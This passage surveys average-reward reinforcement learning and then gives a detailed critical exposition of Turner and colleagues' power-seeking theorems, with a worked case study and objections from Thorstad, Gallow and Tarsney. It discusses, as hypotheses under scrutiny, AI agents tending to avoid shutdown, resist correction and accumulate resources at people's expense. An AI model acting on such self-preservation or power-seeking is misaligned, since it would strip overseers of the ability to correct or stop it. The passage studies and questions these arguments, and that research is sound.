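*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) adopts the recommendation and trains its pricing algorithms on average reward, which it estimates with a running average. *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* (2025), a repost of a paper from 2000, had already warned that even accurate estimates of the optimal discounted values can produce bad policies when γ is close to one. It adjusts the policy's parameters to raise average reward directly, though in general this finds only a local maximum. *Average Reward Adjusted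 Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps a discount factor but adjusts for average reward to get close to Blackwell optimality.

*Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) points out that the average-reward update for a policy's estimated values is not a contraction in any norm so, unlike under discounting, repeating it is not guaranteed to shrink the error. An error that is the same in every state never shrinks. The paper adds a steady-state constraint that the correct values must satisfy. *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning* (2025) studies a method that learns the average reward and the differences between states' values together, under an assumption that makes the average reward the same from every starting state. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) proposes a hierarchical decomposition for problems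 in which the average reward can depend on the starting state.

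## Using average-optimal sets in the theorems on power-seeking

Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell have argued that a highly intelligent agent would tend to seek power whatever its final goal, because power helps with most goals. Bostrom calls this kind of claim instrumental convergence. Critics such as LeCun and Zador replied that it projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) wanted to ground the debate in theorems. They represent highly intelligent behaviour by optimal policies in a finite MDP, hold the environment fixed, and vary the reward function. They conclude that most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open and, when the agent maximises average reward, to move towards larger sets of possible final states. The conclusion about average reward depends on the set Π^avg(R).

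### Why average reward helps

The environment in the case study has eight states. From Centre, the agent can go to Off, where it stays forever, or through Left Door or Right Door into a room that it cannot leave. In the left room, it can stay in Lower Left or alternate between Lower Left and Upper Left, but it cannot stay in Upper Left. In the right room, it can stay in Lower Right, stay in Upper Right, or alternate between them.

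Proposition 6.9 is the one result on optimal actions from Turner and colleagues that covers every discount factor. It requires that the visit distributions available after one action include a relabelled copy of all those available after the other. The case study meets this condition because relabelling the states turns each path through the left room into a path through the right room with the same timing. If there were one extra corridor state before the right room, the condition would fail, because every path on that side would arrive one step later.

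The delay does not affect average reward. The RSDs give only the long-run share of time spent in each state, so they are the same however long the corridor is. The two sides therefore need to match only in where the agent can end up, and many more environments meet this weaker requirement.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues understand power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. If each reward function R is a goal, the highest discounted value V*(s, γ) measures how well an agent starting in s can pursue it. They define

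POWER(s, γ) = ((1−γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)],

where E is the expected value over a distribution of reward functions with bounded rewards. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the state the agent is already in, which it can no longer influence. The factor (1−γ)/γ keeps the measure finite as γ approaches one. In that limit,

POWER(s, 1) = E[ max Σ d(s′)R(s′) over all d in RSD(s) ],

which is the best gain available from s, averaged over reward functions.

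Suppose every state independently gets a reward drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Off allows only one outcome, so its POWER is the average reward of a single state, 1/2. From Lower Right, the agent can stay in the better of two states, and the larger of two uniform draws averages 2/3. From Lower Left, the agent stays if Lower Left has the higher reward and otherwise alternates. Its best gain is half of Lower Left's reward plus half of the larger of the two rewards, which averages

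½ × ½ + ½ × ⅔ = 7/12.

For γ below one, Off and Lower Right have the same POWER as in the limit, while Lower Left has (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ). Its POWER is close to 2/3 when γ is near 0, because an agent that cares only about the next step can choose between the two left-hand states. It falls to 7/12 as γ approaches one, since the agent can visit Upper Left only every other step.

Empowerment, an older measure, is how much an agent's actions can influence what it observes n steps later. Turner and colleagues give an example in which this value depends on whether n is even, so it has no long-run limit, whereas POWER always has one.

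POWER depends heavily on the distribution of reward functions. If we are certain that Off has reward 1 and every other state has reward 0, then Off has POWER 1 and Lower Right has POWER 0. A general claim that Lower Right offers more power therefore needs a way to compare distributions.

### Orbits and "most reward functions"

The orbit of a distribution over reward functions is the set of distributions obtained by permuting which states get which rewards. Turner and colleagues say that one quantity is at least as large as another "for most" distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many distributions make the first quantity strictly larger as make it strictly smaller.

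The definition also applies to a single reward function, treated as a distribution that gives it probability 1. For example, consider a reward of 1 in one state of the case study and 0 in the others. The orbit has eight versions, one for each state that could hold the reward:

- If the reward is in Off, ending in Off is the only average-optimal outcome.
- If it is in any of the four states inside the rooms, every average-optimal policy ends in a room.
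- If it is in Centre or one of the doors, the agent collects it at most once. Every policy has gain 0, so Off and the rooms tie.

The count is therefore four to one in favour of ending somewhere other than Off, with three ties.

When the rewards of all states are drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the joint reward distribution unchanged. Its orbit then has only one member, so an inequality that holds "for most" distributions in the orbit must hold for this one.

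### The theorems and their conditions

The average optimality probability of a set D of RSDs from s is the probability, over reward functions, that some policy in Π^avg(R) has its RSD from s in D. Turner and colleagues compare two such sets using state swaps, which exchange some pairs of states and leave all other states in place. D contains a copy of D′ if a state swap turns every member of D′ into a member of D.

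Proposition 6.12 shows that if RSD(s) contains a copy of RSD_nd(s′), the set of outcomes from state s′ that are strictly best under some reward function, then POWER(s, 1) is at least POWER(s′, 1) for most distributions. If RSD_nd(s) also has a member outside the copy, the reverse inequality does not hold for most distributions.

In the case study, exchanging Lower Left with Lower Right and Upper Left with Upper Right turns both long-run outcomes from Lower Left into outcomes from Lower Right. Lower Right also has the additional outcome of staying in Upper Right, so both parts of the proposition apply. Lower Right has more POWER than Off for most distributions, too. These comparisons are pairwise, so the versions of a distribution that favour Lower Right over Lower Left need not be the ones that favour it over Off.

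Theorem 6.13 concerns where average-optimal policies end up. Let D and D′ be sets of RSDs from the same state s. The theorem has two conditions:

1. D contains a copy of D′.
2. No RSD in D or D′ shares a state with any member of RSD_nd(s) outside them.

Under these conditions, D has at least as high an average optimality probability as D′ for most distributions. The reverse does not hold if D has a member outside the copy that is strictly best under some reward function.

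Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a 1-cycle, a state in which the agent can stay forever. Suppose an agent starting in s can end with certainty in x or in another 1-cycle. Then, for most distributions, staying in x has an average optimality probability no higher than that of the set of all other RSDs. A third such 1-cycle rules out the reverse inequality. Condition 2 holds automatically because x and the alternatives together include every RSD from s.

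### The permutation argument

The proof pairs every distribution that favours D′ with a different distribution that favours D. Let P(D) and P(D′) be the average optimality probabilities under some distribution, and suppose P(D′) is larger. Let Q(D) and Q(D′) be the probabilities after the swap permutes the rewards.

1. Limit the swap to states that appear in D or D′. By condition 2, the other RSDs that can be strictly best do not visit these states, so their average rewards stay the same.
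2. Take a reward function for which some RSD in D′ is best. After the swap, its copy in D has the average reward that the original had before. The only RSDs that could now do better are members of D outside the copy of D′. In either case, some member of D is best, so Q(D) ≥ P(D′).
3. Swapping again restores the original rewards. Applying step 2 to the swapped distribution therefore gives P(D) ≥ Q(D′).
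4. Putting these together, Q(D) ≥ P(D′) > P(D) ≥ Q(D′). The swapped distribution favours D.
5. Two different distributions never become the same distribution after the swap. Each version in the orbit that favours D′ therefore has its own partner that favours D, so the versions favouring D′ cannot be a majority.

Proposition 6.12 follows from the same pairing, with the expected best gain in place of the probability.

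The argument requires no assumption about the size of the rewards or the probability of different reward functions. It shows that the count for D is at least as large as the count it is compared with, but not how much larger.

### Probabilities in the case study

If rewards are independent and uniform, we can calculate how often ending in Off is average-optimal. Six RSDs are available from Centre, but we can ignore alternating in the right room, because it is never the only best one. If Off has reward x, ending there is average-optimal when x is at least as large as the rewards of Lower Right, Upper Right and Lower Left, and the average reward of the two left-hand states.

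The two conditions on the right room hold with probability x². Let L(x) be the probability that the two conditions on the left room hold. This is the area of a region in the unit square:

- L(x) = 3x²/2 for x up to 1/2;
- L(x) = 2x − 1/2 − x²/2 for x from 1/2 to 1.

Integrating x²L(x) over the possible values of x gives 3/320 from the lower half and 217/960 from the upper half. The sum is 113/480, or about 0.235. This lies between 1/4, the value if the agent could never alternate in the left room, and 1/5, the value if it could also stay in Upper Left.

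| Long-run outcome from Centre | Probability that it is average-optimal |
|---|---|
| Stay in Off | 113/480 ≈ 0.235 |
| Stay in Lower Left | 96/480 = 0.200 |
| Alternate in the left room | 45/480 ≈ 0.094 |
| Stay in Lower Right | 113/480 ≈ 0.235 |
| Stay in Upper Right | 113/480 ≈ 0.235 |
| Alternate in the right room | 0 |

The probability of ending in the left room is 141/480, or about 0.294, and the probability for the right room is 226/480, or about 0.471. Both exceed the probability for Off, as Theorem 6.13 requires.

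The table also shows why the theorem needs condition 2. Swapping Off and Lower Left makes "stay in Off" a copy of "stay in Lower Left", so condition 1 holds for these two outcomes. But staying in Lower Left is average-optimal with probability 0.200, compared with 0.235 for staying in Off. Alternating in the left room also uses Lower Left, so even when Lower Left has a high reward, alternating is often better than staying there. If we add the alternating outcome to the set that contains Lower Left, condition 2 holds and the left room is more likely than Off to be average-optimal.

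The majority can be much larger when one action leaves more outcomes open. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's informal explanation of the theory, gives an example from Tic-Tac-Toe in which every move but one ends the game, and the remaining move keeps five final positions open. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed and the agent cares enough about the future, this move is optimal with probability 50 per cent, and each of the others with probability 10 per cent.

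### From ending elsewhere to avoiding shutdown

Turner and colleagues represent shutdown as a terminal state, which an agent cannot leave once it enters. In the case study this state is Off, so an agent that ends in one of the rooms can never have entered Off. They therefore conclude from Corollary 6.14, which concerns where agents end up, that average-optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown.

The same inference fails for a 1-cycle that the agent can leave. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can idle in the centre of a room. For most reward functions, average-optimal policies do not keep the robot there forever, but it may still cross the centre on its way elsewhere.

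The Pac-Man example shows that the conclusion may apply only to immediate shutdown. When a ghost catches the player, the game enters a terminal state that displays the final configuration. If moving left means immediate death, that move leads to one terminal state, while the other moves leave thousands of long-run outcomes open, including game-over screens from later deaths. Corollary 6.14 therefore supports avoiding the immediate death, but it does not show that most reward functions favour staying alive for ever.

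When transitions are random, a policy can belong to the favoured set and still usually end in shutdown. Suppose an agent can enter Off, stay where it is, or press a button that leads to Off with probability 0.9 and to Garden, another terminal state, with probability 0.1. The button's RSD is 0.9 in Off and 0.1 in Garden, so it is among the corollary's alternatives to staying in Off. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal policies must tend to avoid the terminal state completely. This follows from the corollary in deterministic environments but not in random ones.

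### Where agents end up and which way they go

Turner and colleagues warn that Theorem 6.13 is about where average-optimal agents end up, not the actions they take to get there. In the three-route example, an agent that ends in Home may have gone there directly or through Wait. The theorem can still be used to compare actions at a fork, where two actions lead to sets of RSDs that do not overlap. If one action's set contains a copy of the other's and condition 2 holds, the action with the larger set tends to be average-optimal and, by Proposition 6.12, also tends to lead to more POWER.

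Without such a fork, the action that leads to more POWER can be less likely to be optimal. In another of their examples with uniform independent rewards, going north leads to a state whose POWER at γ = 1 is 3/4, and going north-east leads to one whose POWER is 2/3. But as γ approaches one, the probability of being optimal tends to 1/3 for north and 2/3 for north-east.

Every long-run outcome that can be strictly best after going north-east is also available after going north, so going north loses no average reward. The preference for north-east must come from rewards collected along the way, which affect Π*(R,1) but not Π^avg(R). Whether agents tend to seek POWER can therefore depend on whether we use optimality probability at γ = 1 or average optimality probability.

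### The objection to counting permutations

A result that holds for most reward functions in an orbit is informative about a real agent only if the agent's reward function is about as likely to be one member of the orbit as another, and designers do not choose among permutations at random. For example, a robot's reward might rise smoothly as it approaches a charging station. Most permutations of this reward function scatter high and low rewards around the room in a pattern that no designer would choose.

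Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their definition gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although some may be more likely in practice, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to find members of the orbit that do not encourage harmful power-seeking. This claim about how hard reward functions are to specify is plausible, but the theorems do not prove it. In the case study, a designer can easily make the agent shut down by giving Off the highest reward. It would be harder to write a reward function for an agent that does useful work and also accepts shutdown when asked, but a count of permutations does not measure this difficulty.

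Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls permutations "motivationally inert". Thorstad considers an agent in the case study with reward 3 in Off, 2 in Lower Left and Upper Left, 1 in Lower Right and Upper Right, and 0 elsewhere. The agent ends in Off. The orbit of this reward function contains 1,680 reward functions. By a direct count for average reward, Off is the only best outcome in 321 of them, some other outcome is better in 1,210, and there are ties in 149. Most of them favour avoiding Off, which is consistent with Corollary 6.14's guarantee that the majority cannot favour Off. But the agent maximises the reward function it has, so the other 1,679 do not change what it does.

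Thorstad suggests that the most natural way to make the count relevant is to say that this agent was lucky, meaning that a slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it a permuted reward function. That is an empirical claim about how design and training produce goals. Swapping rewards in a list is simple, but the change in training needed to produce that swap might be very large.

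The count also depends on how we divide the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states where the agent performs harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering it. For example, if Dreamland has ten states, the agent can stay in any of them, and rewards are independent and uniform, then ending in Dreamland is average-optimal with probability about 0.76, compared with 0.235 for the single state Off.

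Thorstad presents this as a dilemma for Turner and colleagues. If the prediction is right, adding Dreamland is an easy way to make agents harmless. If it is wrong because an agent would value all the Dreamland states alike, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and we can infer little from shutdown being a single state. The theorems still hold, since adding Dreamland produces a different MDP. But the example shows that using them to predict behaviour requires a reason to treat each state in the model as a separate possible goal.

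### From shutdown to power over people

Showing that agents tend to avoid shutdown would still not show that they tend to take power from people. POWER measures how well an agent can pursue its own goals, and Thorstad points out that an agent could seek it to benefit humanity or save whales. Turner and colleagues conjecture that, when γ is close to one, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. But they write that they do not yet formally understand when POWER-seeking policies disempower others, and that their results do not prove that superintelligent agents will seek power.

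Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* uses decision theory to test instrumental convergence under the favourable assumption that an agent's desires are a random sample from all possible desires. These desires rank complete ways the world could be, whereas Turner and colleagues assign rewards to states. Gallow finds a bias towards choices that leave more choices for later, which resembles the tendency towards larger sets of RSDs. Gallow also finds biases towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving the agent's desires, but no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources. In the case study, avoiding Off also keeps choices open, because Off allows no further choices. In other decisions, the option that protects the agent may leave it fewer choices.

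Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much. Without information about an agent's goals, we cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. Proposition 6.12 similarly does not rank two states when neither set of RSDs contains a suitable copy of the other. Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power.

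### Turner's later assessment

In the doctoral dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) argued from the theorems that, because most possible goals conflict with human ones, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. This argument infers a probability for an actual agent from a count of possible goals, and critics of counting permutations reject that inference.

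In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". Turner objects that it portrays the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning unrealistically. Training uses rewards to adjust a policy, and the trained agent need not aim to maximise them. If so, we could not predict the agent's behaviour from Π^avg(R) even if we knew the reward function exactly.

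The note mentions follow-up work that does not assume optimal policies. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) considers a range of decision rules, including random choice and choices learned from experience. Many of these rules are retargetable, which roughly means that changing their parameters can direct them towards different outcomes. The paper shows that this property is enough to produce power-seeking tendencies, even if trained agents do not maximise reward. The result still describes what happens for most parameter settings, so applying it to a particular system requires evidence about which settings its designers and training are likely to produce.
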